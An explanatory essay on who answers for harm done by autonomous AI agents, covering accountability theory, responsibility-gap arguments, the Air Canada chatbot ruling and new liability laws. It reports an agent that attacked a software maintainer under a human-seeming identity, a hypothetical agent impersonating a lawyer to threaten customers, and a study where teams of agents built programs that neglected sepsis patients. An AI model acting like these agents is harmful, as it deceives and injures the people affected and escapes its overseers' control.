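# Accountability for generative AI that runs with little human oversight: what ethics boards and codes of conduct achieve

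## What it means to hold someone to account for an AI system

Accountability for generative AI concerns who must explain the harm a system causes, to whom, and what happens if the explanation is poor. Generative AI is software that learns patterns from very large collections of data and uses them to produce new text, images or computer code. Most people first used it through a chatbot, where they typed a request, read the reply and decided what to do with it. Companies now also sell agents, which are generative AI systems that use software tools to carry out many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. For example, an agent can send an email as well as draft it.

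When an AI agent does damage, the decision that caused it may not have been made by any employee. Companies that build and use these systems have responded with ethics boards, codes of conduct and public promises, but people disagree about whether any of these make the companies answerable, partly because the meaning of accountability is disputed. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield, 2026) calls the concept "conceptually unsettled". *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, by the philosopher Theodore Lechterman (2021), reports that some writers use the term to mean little more than traceable software, while others use it for nearly everything that could make a system morally justifiable.

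### The parts of accountability

Several writers on AI have borrowed a narrower definition of accountability from public administration. Mark Bovens set it out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) to help determine whether European officials really answered to anyone. Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is the person or body to which the actor owes an account, such as a superior, a journalist, a parliament or a court. The definition has seven conditions: the actor and the forum have a relationship; the actor has a duty; the duty is to explain and justify; the explanation concerns the actor's own conduct; the forum can ask questions; the forum can pass judgement; and the actor may face consequences.

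Scholars had disagreed about whether the last condition belonged in the definition. Bovens thought it did, because the possibility of consequences, even if nobody ever imposes them, distinguishes answering to someone from volunteering information. Bovens preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions" so that the definition would cover ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anybody but still win redress for people. Bad publicity also counts as a consequence, as does a forum's power to block a decision, which is directly relevant to ethics boards with a veto.

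In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) applies the scheme to AI and adds a final stage, updating the system, reasoning that the purpose of accountability is to protect people from the next failure. Kun's forums include a manager who reviews developers' work, a regulator that audits a company, and a campaign group that runs its own audit and publishes the results.

This definition excludes some things that often pass for accountability. One is publishing information, since nobody in particular has to read it, question it or act on it. Another is human oversight, meaning arrangements by which people watch, approve, correct or stop what a system does. Oversight belongs to what Bovens calls control, a wider category that includes orders, incentives and rules laid down in advance. An employee with a stop button controls an agent, but neither the employee nor the employer necessarily has to explain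 to anyone later why the button wasn't pressed.

Legal liability is a duty in law to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. It is one kind of consequence that those held to account may face, but liability and accountability can each exist without the other. A company may pay a settlement without explaining anything, and a minister may resign over a failure for which no court would fine anyone.

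The line between accountability and moral responsibility is harder to draw, because philosophers disagree about it. Lechterman gives the case of someone who commits a crime after long psychological trauma. We may think the act was truly theirs and still think it unfair to blame them fully. On the view behind that example, a person must be responsible before anyone can hold them to account. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology whom Lechterman discusses, took the looser view that people may have to answer for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine did even though they are not to blame. Bovens's definition fits Nissenbaum's usage better because it doesn't require guilt. Some philosophers hold that there is a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning system did. They could be right about blame, and a company could still have to explain itself and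 pay.

### Who builds, runs and uses an agent

The developer is the company that builds a model or the product around it, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. The EU's AI Act makes nearly the same distinction. Under its definitions, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, a "provider" develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A company can be both. The Act assigns duties by role, but an amendment has moved the start of the duties for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

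Real products often involve more than two parties. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue*, write that generative AI involves "many more hands" because other firms adapt a model after its release and access it through cloud services. Bovens had described the older version of this problem in public offices, where so many people handle a decision that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Most sellers of agents therefore rely on a model that another company made. Staufer and colleagues also observe that when businesses use a platform to assemble their own agents, the platform cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect the model.

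The user is whoever makes the initial request. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), the user can be a person or another AI system, so an agent may have no human user for a given task. The person harmed may be none of these parties.

### How much is left for a person to do

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers meant it to run without the user's involvement. They grade it by the role left to the user:

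1. Operator: the user plans the work and takes the decisions, and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator: both plan and work, and the user can edit what the agent produces or take over at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent leads, asking for advice and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over.
4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, lacks a password or needs a signature for a consequential step.
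5. Observer: the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Engineers have used such scales for decades, first for undersea robots and later for cars. This one has caught on quickly for agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents that companies build for their own use, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

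Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision. The same model with the same tools can run at any of the five levels, depending on when its makers require it to stop and ask. If they are right, a high level of autonomy always results from a human choice, which someone can in principle explain. They also see a weakness at level 4, where a bored user may approve everything without looking.

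In Staufer and colleagues' index, which describes products as they stood at the end of 2025, chat assistants mostly ran at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 or 5. People set up business agents step by step, at level 1 or 2, but the finished agents often ran at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a database change. Four of the 30 agents in the index had no documented way to stop them.

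Users as well as developers determine a system's level of autonomy, which can change after release. Anthropic's usage figures, which The Decoder reported in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, show that new users of its coding agent Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and that users grant it more freedom as they gain experience.

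### One cancelled holiday, three ways

An invented case shows how the scale relates to the definition. Two customers of a travel firm share a surname. One writes to cancel a holiday, and the firm cancels the other customer's holiday instead.

Suppose a clerk made the mistake by hand. There are then two accountability relations, because the firm owes the customer an explanation and the clerk owes one to a manager. The clerk can explain that the surname matched, the phone was ringing, and the booking number went unchecked. The manager can ask further questions, compare the answers with the firm's procedure and judge the clerk careless. The clerk may get a warning, and the firm owes a refund, which a court can order if the firm refuses. The customer doesn't need to learn which clerk it was because, as Bovens points out, a forum can hold the organisation itself to account without identifying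 the individual. All seven conditions hold in both relations.

At level 4, an AI system reads the message, finds the booking and prepares the cancellation, and the clerk only has to approve it. The customer still deals with the same firm. Within the firm, the clerk can explain the approval but not the choice of booking, which came from a model that neither clerk nor manager can inspect very far. The clerk's work is also harder to judge, since the old procedure doesn't specify how long to spend checking the fortieth draft of the morning when the first thirty-nine were fine. The manager can still issue a warning, but it won't correct the faulty match.

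In the third version the agent acts alone, at level 5. When the email arrives, it cancels the holiday and sends a polite confirmation. The customer can still demand a refund from the firm, and a court can still order one, provided the law counts the agent's act as the firm's own. But no clerk is involved, and nobody at the firm decided to cancel this booking. A manager can answer only for the earlier, more general decisions to buy the product and let it cancel holidays without a signature. There may be no log of the cancellation itself, since 12 of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index offered no monitoring of use, or only a notice that a usage limit had been reached.

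If somebody typed a question to the agent, it would probably return a fluent answer, but it has no duty to give one and nothing to lose by it. Lechterman reports a contrary view from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who hold that an AI system can be accountable because people can modify or delete it. Modifying or deleting a system seems closer to repair than to a consequence in Bovens's sense, and it is Kun's final stage, the update, without the earlier stages. The developer, who may know best why the model confuses surnames, need not deal with the customer at all.

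The explanation therefore weakens first, and judgement weakens with it, because a manager cannot assess reasons that nobody can give. Consequences still follow, but they fall on people further and further removed from whoever could have prevented the mistake. The relation between customer and firm weakens least, partly because this is an easy example in which the customer knows the firm's name and a lost holiday has a price.

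### What companies have set up

Companies have adopted several kinds of measures to fill gaps in accountability. An ethics board is a group, inside or outside a company, that reviews the ethics or safety of its products. Some boards only advise, as Microsoft's Aether committee does. A few can make binding decisions on certain matters, as Meta's Oversight Board can on whether a particular post stays up. A code of conduct is a written set of rules or principles that a company, profession or industry adopts for itself. Safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, are more technical documents that typically set out the dangers a developer will test for and the precautions it will take. Staufer and colleagues' index of 30 agents records references to a framework of this general kind for half of them and none for ten. A voluntary commitment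 is a public promise, often made to a government, that carries no legal penalty of its own.

| Measure | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory board | The company, in a charter | Nobody | Nobody, though members can resign or speak out |
| Board with a veto | The company, in a charter or contract | The company, on the listed matters | The board, as far as the charter or contract allows |
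| Code of conduct | A company, profession or industry body | Employees or members | The employer, or a disciplinary body of peers |
| Safety framework | The developer | The developer and its staff | Its own managers and directors, or a regulator where a statute requires the framework |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies, often with a government | The companies that sign | No court on the promise alone; the press, customers and investors can react |

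The company helps write nearly all of these, and in several rows it also enforces them. With codes of conduct, this limits who can be held to account. When a doctor breaks a medical code, a tribunal of other doctors can judge the case, and Bovens counts this as a full form of accountability. A company's own code makes the travel clerk answer to the travel firm, but it doesn't make the firm answer to anyone. Companies make voluntary commitments to the public at large, but Bovens doubted that accountability to the public was complete, since the power to judge and impose consequences was often lacking.

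An organisation can also answer well to one forum and badly to another. Lechterman cites a study that found the World Bank remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. An ethics board could report faithfully to a company's directors and still leave the company unaccountable to the customer with the cancelled holiday.

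### The two disputes

People disagree about whether autonomy creates an accountability gap, a situation in which harm has occurred but no actor can be made to explain it and bear the consequences. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions leave nobody who could be held to account, and that no effort can change this while the arrangement lasts. Their example is an agent, running on the open-source software OpenClaw, that attacked the volunteer maintainer of a software project after the project rejected its code. The agent used a human-seeming identity and its operator could not be identified, so the case already failed Bovens's first condition. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) also finds that the necessary structures are missing, but treats them as something engineers and lawyers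 can build, chiefly by recording who and what contributed to each action. Others deny that there is a gap in principle, because somebody built the agent and somebody switched it on, and the law can hold either of them to account.

The other dispute is whether companies can close such gaps themselves. Those who think so can point out that a developer knows its systems better than any regulator and can change its rules quickly. They can also argue that much depends on a board's design, above all on who appoints its members and whether its decisions are binding. Critics reply that a body the company creates, pays and can abolish hardly counts as a forum. Some call the result ethics washing, the use of ethical language or bodies to look responsible or avoid regulation without changing conduct. Staufer and colleagues lean towards the critics, at least on disclosure. They found no public information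 for 135 of the 240 safety entries in their index, and took this as a sign that voluntary reporting is not enough.

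## The view that autonomy leaves nobody to answer

When the travel firm's AI agent cancels the wrong holiday, nobody has chosen to cancel that booking. Philosophers who believe in a responsibility gap think there is no culprit for companies to hide, because the people who built the machine and the people who switched it on both lack something that fair blame requires.

### Matthias's argument from knowledge and control

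The standard form of the argument comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias was thinking of lifts, a robot dog and a Mars rover. He starts from the ordinary idea that we can justly blame people only if they knew the relevant facts about what they were doing and could have chosen to do something else.

The manufacturer of an ordinary machine states in the manual what the machine will do. An operator who then uses it has control of it and accepts responsibility for the results. If you burn your house down with a candle that burns normally, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the maker is at fault because no one expects candles to explode. Sometimes neither is at fault, as when a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole because a sandstorm has cut visibility and radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive. In such cases we blame nobody and share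 the cost, for example through taxes or insurance.

Matthias argues that learning machines make this exception common:

1. Fair blame for an outcome requires knowledge of the relevant facts and control over what happens.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it picks up in use as well as on its original program, so its maker cannot predict or control its particular actions.
3. The operator can't either, because the manual no longer describes what the machine will do, and the machine may work too fast, or have too much information, for a person to supervise it.
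4. For a growing class of harmful actions, therefore, nobody meets the conditions for blame.
5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of how it works. Its manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually be as short as possible and still have been unable to predict this wait.

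Makers lose control of their software to varying degrees. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct it. In a neural network, the kind of software behind today's generative models, the knowledge is stored in a large table of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so the maker has to test the network and watch what it does. The maker of an autonomous agent has even less control, since they may not learn of a fault until long afterwards.

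The argument needs one adjustment for generative AI. Matthias relied heavily on machines that keep learning after delivery, whereas a generative model's weights normally stay fixed between releases. But an agent reads and acts on emails, web pages and files that neither its developer nor its deployer wrote. Its surroundings still shape its behaviour in ways the developer cannot predict, so step 2 holds.

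A footnote causes more difficulty, because in it Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, then sets this aside as "a different point". That responsibility is separate from the question of who is to blame for what the lift did that morning, but it is almost all that matters when we ask who owes the executive an explanation. Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, although a person can have one without the other.

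### Four gaps instead of one

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias described only one of at least four gaps. The table gives an invented generative AI example of each.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who can fairly take the blame, given what they intended, knew or controlled | A chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person, although its developer and deployer both tested it with care |
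| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to one another | A doctor signs a treatment plan that a model drafted and cannot tell the patient why it recommends one drug over another |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to a public forum | A council uses a vendor's model to answer housing appeals, and the vendor won't disclose the instructions it gave the model |
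| Active responsibility | Designers and users who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | An engineer lets an agent delete customer records and regards its mistakes as another department's problem |

Active responsibility concerns what people do before anything goes wrong, while the other forms concern who answers afterwards. The gaps also make one another worse, because people who can escape blame have less reason to take care, and their victims are less likely to be compensated. A technical fix for one gap may do little for another. For example, the engineer in the last row could have perfect records of every deletion and still not care.

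Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that learning machines created the culpability gap. Bureaucracies and corporations were causing harm for which nobody was culpable long before machine learning, and AI has made the problem worse by adding opacity and more participants. They call Matthias's position "fatalism" because it treats the gap as new and intractable. They think better design of the whole system, including the people in it, could narrow the gap. They are just as critical of those who see no problem. Their version of the view is easier to defend than Matthias's, but it depends on facts about organisations as well as machines.

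### Many hands in many companies

Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society* described the organisational side and named four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) updates them for machine learning.

The best-known problem is that of "many hands", which Bovens saw in public offices. Nissenbaum stressed that the immediate cause of a mishap may be far removed from the people whose decisions led to it. In machine learning, one group may define the task and choose the data, another may train the model, and a third may monitor it in use. A bias can enter with the data and grow during model selection, so no single group produced it.

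The barrier of "bugs" is the habit of treating software errors as a natural hazard that nobody has to answer for. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because people expect a statistical model to be wrong some of the time. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 percent. Its developers can attribute any single missed cancer to the expected 6 percent of errors. If accuracy later falls well below the promised figure, they can still call the failure a bug instead of admitting negligence. The usual word for a chatbot's invented facts, "hallucination", can excuse developers in the same way.

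Nissenbaum's other two barriers are the computer as scapegoat and ownership without liability. People blame the computer because it now does work they would once have blamed a person for, though Nissenbaum thought this made no more sense than blaming a bullet for a shooting. Software companies claim full property rights in their products but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what the products do.

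The many hands now often belong to different companies. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe businesses that build applications on AI models running on a provider's servers. The provider keeps control of the model, but its customers may use it in ways the provider never hears about. Each company knows its direct partners, and perhaps their partners, but little beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon". They argue that in many cases no company knows or controls enough of both production and use to assess the risks reliably.

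This leads to much the same conclusion as Matthias's argument, but for a different reason. Matthias thought people had lost knowledge and control. In the supply chain, people still have a good deal of both, but they are divided among the parties, and none has enough to foresee the harm and prevent it.

Contracts widen the accountability gap. Cobbe and colleagues find that providers reserve the right to change or withdraw their services at will, while disclaiming legal responsibility for the results of their use. Small customers usually have to accept these terms as they are. The chain of components can also differ from one run to the next, because one component's output may determine which component runs after it. A customer who asks why a holiday disappeared may therefore get three answers, all possibly sincere: the travel firm blames its software vendor, the vendor blames the model, and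 the model's developer says its terms of service exclude such claims.

### Blame that lands on the nearest person

In practice, somebody often does take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that it tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

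One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading they relied on instead was misleading. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident, and chose to keep the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the meltdown, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

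Elish saw the same pattern in the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's self-driving mode had switched off the emergency braking that came with the car. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver, who had been looking down, might face charges.

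Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, and blame fell on its software and manufacturer. Elish points out that the press reported those accidents only after months of inquiry, and that the technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned. Operators are more likely to become crumple zones straight after a well-publicised accident, when they are more visible than the designers.

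The travel clerk who approves an agent's fortieth cancellation of the morning is in a similar position. If the firm disciplines the clerk for a mistake, someone will seem to have answered for it, whether or not a person in that job could have caught it. Elish's argument helps explain why accountability gaps can go unnoticed. But it gives little support to the view that nobody is responsible, because Elish objects that blame misses designers and managers who may have had at least as much control as the operator.

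### What generative agents add

Matthias's lift could only stop, wait, or go up or down. A generative model can produce almost any text or code, and an agent can act on that output, so nobody can write the list of expected behaviours that is supposed to pass control to the operator. Developers learn much of what a new model can do by testing it after training, and users discover more after its release.

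Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* that developers cannot see how a model reaches its conclusions, users cannot fully control it, and organisations struggle to trace its decisions afterwards. These problems are more serious when an agent acts for a particular person. It may write to others in the user's name although the user neither knows how it chose its words nor had much chance to change them.

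Long chains of action make errors harder to trace. If an agent misreads a file at its twelfth step and pays the wrong supplier at its hundredth, every step in between may look sensible given the one before. Agents can also trigger one another's actions. When one company's agent emails an offer and another's replies with an order, each company may truthfully say that its own agent responded reasonably to the message it received.

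### Teams of agents that leave safety to one another

Something similar can happen within a single team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents that ran on the same model and shared a goal. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Since treatment cost $4,000, no program could do both, and the agents had to decide how far to favour patients over the budget.

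In the basic team, a project-manager agent split the work into eight parts and gave each part to a coding agent. The coding agents could not message one another. The researchers tried five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually running each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

The teams' programs missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The drop was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The order changed on a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, 3 points, and the other models lost between 12 and 17. A company that had tested only the single agent could not have predicted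 how the team would behave, and it could not have learned much about the team's performance on one task by testing it on the other. This is fairly direct evidence for the premise that deployers lack foresight.

To find out why the teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model check the transcripts of the sepsis runs for whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams were less likely to do these things. Controlling for the three behaviours reduced the single agent's advantage across the models from about 24 points to about 4, which was not statistically significant. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychological studies of bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present. The coding agents mostly kept to their assigned parts, as people usually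 want them to, and none looked after the program as a whole. Teams behaved similarly in the news task, but this consistently explained part of the drop only for Opus 4.7.

Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. Group chat helped with some models. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap with the single agent, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Nor, on the sepsis task, did telling every coder that safety was its personal responsibility. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to write a safety specification before dividing up the work. This brought every model's team back to roughly the single agent's level on sepsis, and every model's except Opus 4.6's on news. A safety lead without the specification helped with only some models. The experiments covered only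 Claude models, and the researchers designed the software tasks so that making the software safe meant giving something else up, so the size of the effect in ordinary business use is unknown.

The results are a good example for the gap view, since agents that each did a reasonable job produced a dangerous program together. But much also depended on the people who set up the team, since changing the job descriptions changed the outcome. The researchers had full transcripts, so they could establish for each run whether any agent had checked the program. A company that now runs such a team without a safety lead has less excuse for failing to foresee a dangerous result. Naming an AI agent as the lead may prevent harm, but it doesn't settle which person has to explain the harm that still occurs.

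### The strong claim and the weaker one

These arguments support two claims that often go by the same name. The stronger claim is that nobody can be responsible for some of the harm that autonomous systems do. The weaker claim is that somebody is responsible, but the victim or a court cannot find them or make them answer. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) finds the usual concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two concepts, "epistemic responsibility gaps" for problems of knowledge and "control misalignments" for problems of control.

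Matthias's argument is the main support for the strong claim, but it supports only a narrower one. It gives good reason to think that people who built and ran a learning system with reasonable care may not deserve blame for a particular action they could not foresee. It doesn't show that nobody is responsible for releasing the system or for giving it the power to act. Knowing that mistakes of a certain kind will happen may be enough to make people responsible for those decisions. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because it cannot rule out an error in any given case. But we routinely blame people on the basis of such knowledge, as when we call a driver reckless for speeding past a school, even though the driver doesn't know which child might step into the road.

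Matthias's remaining defence is that there may be no safer machine and that society cannot do without the risky one. That may be true of a Mars rover, but it is hard to believe of an agent that cancels holidays by itself when the same product could ask a clerk first.

The weaker claim has much better support. Nissenbaum's barriers, the supply chain and the moral crumple zone all involve people who had some share in the outcome, and help explain why nobody holds them to account. Cooper and colleagues call tracing harm through reused models "an addressable technical challenge". Cobbe and colleagues accept that a single organisation may still be the right one to hold to account, though it has become harder to identify. In the OpenClaw case, where an agent attacked a volunteer software maintainer, the agent presumably had an operator, but nobody could identify them.

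The strong claim is harder to dismiss when many companies are involved. An investigator with complete records might find that a dozen companies each made a small and excusable contribution to a serious harm. If one company had put the arrangement together, we could ask it to explain that decision, but a long supply chain may have no such company. This argument depends more on the number of contributors, known as the problem of many hands, than on machine learning, and it would apply even if every model in the chain were predictable.

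The difference between the claims matters mainly for the remedy, since the victim gets no answer either way. If nobody is responsible, society has to decide who should pay without being at fault. If someone is responsible but out of reach, better records and a forum with the power to demand them could help. Those who deny that there is a gap think the law can make someone in the chain answer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit over software that screens job applicants, the plaintiff asked a court to hold the software's vendor responsible.

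## The view that some person or company is always answerable

Matthias asked who controlled a machine at the moment it did harm. Philosophers who deny that there is a responsibility gap look at the earlier decision to build the machine, switch it on and give it work. They think a person who hands work to an unpredictable system can answer for that choice, whatever the system does next. Legislators and courts have mostly reached a similar result in a different way, since the law can make a company pay without settling whether anybody deserves blame.

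### Answering for the decision to deploy

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp give the argument a clear form in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023). On their account, a responsibility gap would need a harm that calls for blame and has nobody who can fairly bear it. They argue that this never happens, because there are only two possibilities:

- Somebody took an unreasonable risk in designing, selling, approving or using the machine. That person deserves blame indirectly, for the earlier decision, in the way we blame a driver who falls asleep at the wheel for setting out exhausted.
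- Everybody took reasonable care. The harm was then an accident, nobody deserves blame for it, and so no blame has gone missing.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the real problem is how much risk a machine poses. They say a machine has a "control gap" when it is less safe than morality requires. A booking agent that cancels one holiday in fifty by mistake would have a control gap even if its owner accepted the blame every time.

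In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) disagrees with both the pessimists who want a moratorium on AI systems and the optimists who hope to bridge the responsibility gap, because both assume that the gap exists. Tigard treats moral responsibility as a flexible set of practices, such as asking for reasons, objecting and demanding change, and thinks we can extend them to new technology. This position is bolder than Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's, and harder to defend where it extends those practices to the machine itself, which has nothing at stake when we object to what it did. It is more persuasive about the people around the machine, whom we can still question.

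Peter Königs argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022) that people who believe in a responsibility gap must specify when it occurs. Autonomy alone doesn't create one, since someone who knowingly releases a dangerous autonomous machine is plainly responsible for the result. Königs also asks why a gap would matter, and finds the usual worries, about bad consequences and the ethics of war, weaker than they look. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, distinguishes people who doubt that gaps exist from people who accept them but see little cause for concern, and Königs offers arguments for both positions. A more recent chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), also concludes that autonomous AI doesn't cause a responsibility gap.

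### Harm that nobody foresaw

The argument is easiest to accept when the deployer knew what kind of mistake to expect. If a travel firm has seen its AI agent confuse surnames and still lets it cancel bookings without a check, the firm has taken a known risk and can be asked to explain why.

Suppose the firm asks its agent to clear a backlog of complaints, and the agent writes to customers posing as a lawyer and threatens to sue them. Nobody at the firm had imagined this. The fact that everyone knows AI agents do odd things doesn't seem enough to blame the firm, because by that standard we could blame anybody who uses an agent for anything it does. But the firm could have prevented the letters without predicting them. It chose to give the agent a mailbox and let messages go out unread, and it could have limited what the agent was able to do.

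Harms also become easier to foresee as warnings accumulate. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says that users can give agents much less specific instructions than traditional software required, so an agent may misinterpret them or do something unexpected. A firm that deploys an agent after reading this has a weaker excuse for not foreseeing such behaviour than the buyer of the lift in Matthias's 2004 example.

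The hardest cases are those in which restricting the agent wouldn't have helped. Two companies might each test an agent carefully and limit its powers, yet the agents might still do serious damage through an exchange that neither company could have anticipated. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would have to call this a blameless accident. Matthias would agree that nobody deserves blame, so they would disagree only about whether that leaves a responsibility gap. But before anyone can call the damage an accident, someone has to establish that both companies took reasonable care, which requires the companies to explain what they did. The philosophical case therefore supports accountability better than it proves that someone is always to blame.

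### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot came from a dispute with Air Canada over a small sum. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot told Moffatt that the airline offered reduced bereavement fares, and that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept such claims after travel.

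Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid C$794.98 to fly out and C$845.38 to fly back, and applied for a partial refund within a week. After further emails, an Air Canada representative admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative pointed to the linked page and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still couldn't agree on a refund, and Moffatt brought a claim to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal without a lawyer.

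In the Civil Resolution Tribunal case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and gave no reason. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood the airline to be suggesting "in effect" that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, though retellings of the case often have the airline claiming this outright. Rivers called it "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was simply part of the website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

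The legal claim was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Rivers found all five. The airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should have to compare the two. Its argument based on its contract terms also failed, because it described the terms without producing them. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. With interest and tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02.

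Business Law Today points out that this is not a court decision. The facts also made the case unusually easy to decide: Moffatt had a screenshot, the loss was easy to calculate, and the company that ran the chatbot also sold the tickets. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the kind of chatbot it used, so the ruling doesn't establish whether generative AI was involved. Rivers could find carelessness without examining the software, partly because the airline offered so little in its defence. A company that could show thorough testing might have had a better defence against the finding of carelessness, but it probably would have done no better arguing that someone else was responsible for what its chatbot said.

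### Laws against blaming the machine

California has turned the main point of Rivers's ruling into a statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Connecticut's rule is narrower. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, a law in effect since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

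AB 316 stops defendants from using "the AI did it" as a defense, but they can still offer evidence that their system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another party was at fault. A developer may still argue that no reasonable developer could have expected the AI to act as it did, so much of Matthias's argument survives as a dispute about evidence in a particular case. The statute also doesn't give victims a new ground for suing.

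The European Union has gone further for certain kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. The directive also makes proof easier in three ways:

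1. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case.
2. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.
3. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

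These rules address much of what makes AI cases difficult, but only for some victims. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so it would not have helped Moffatt or a rejected job applicant. Companies cannot bring claims under it. Makers also escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, a defence that resembles Matthias's argument. Countries may exclude that defence for some products.

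Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and the new rules apply only to products that reach the market after that date. Until a country passes its own law, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. Some governments left themselves little time. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025, a year after the directive entered into force.

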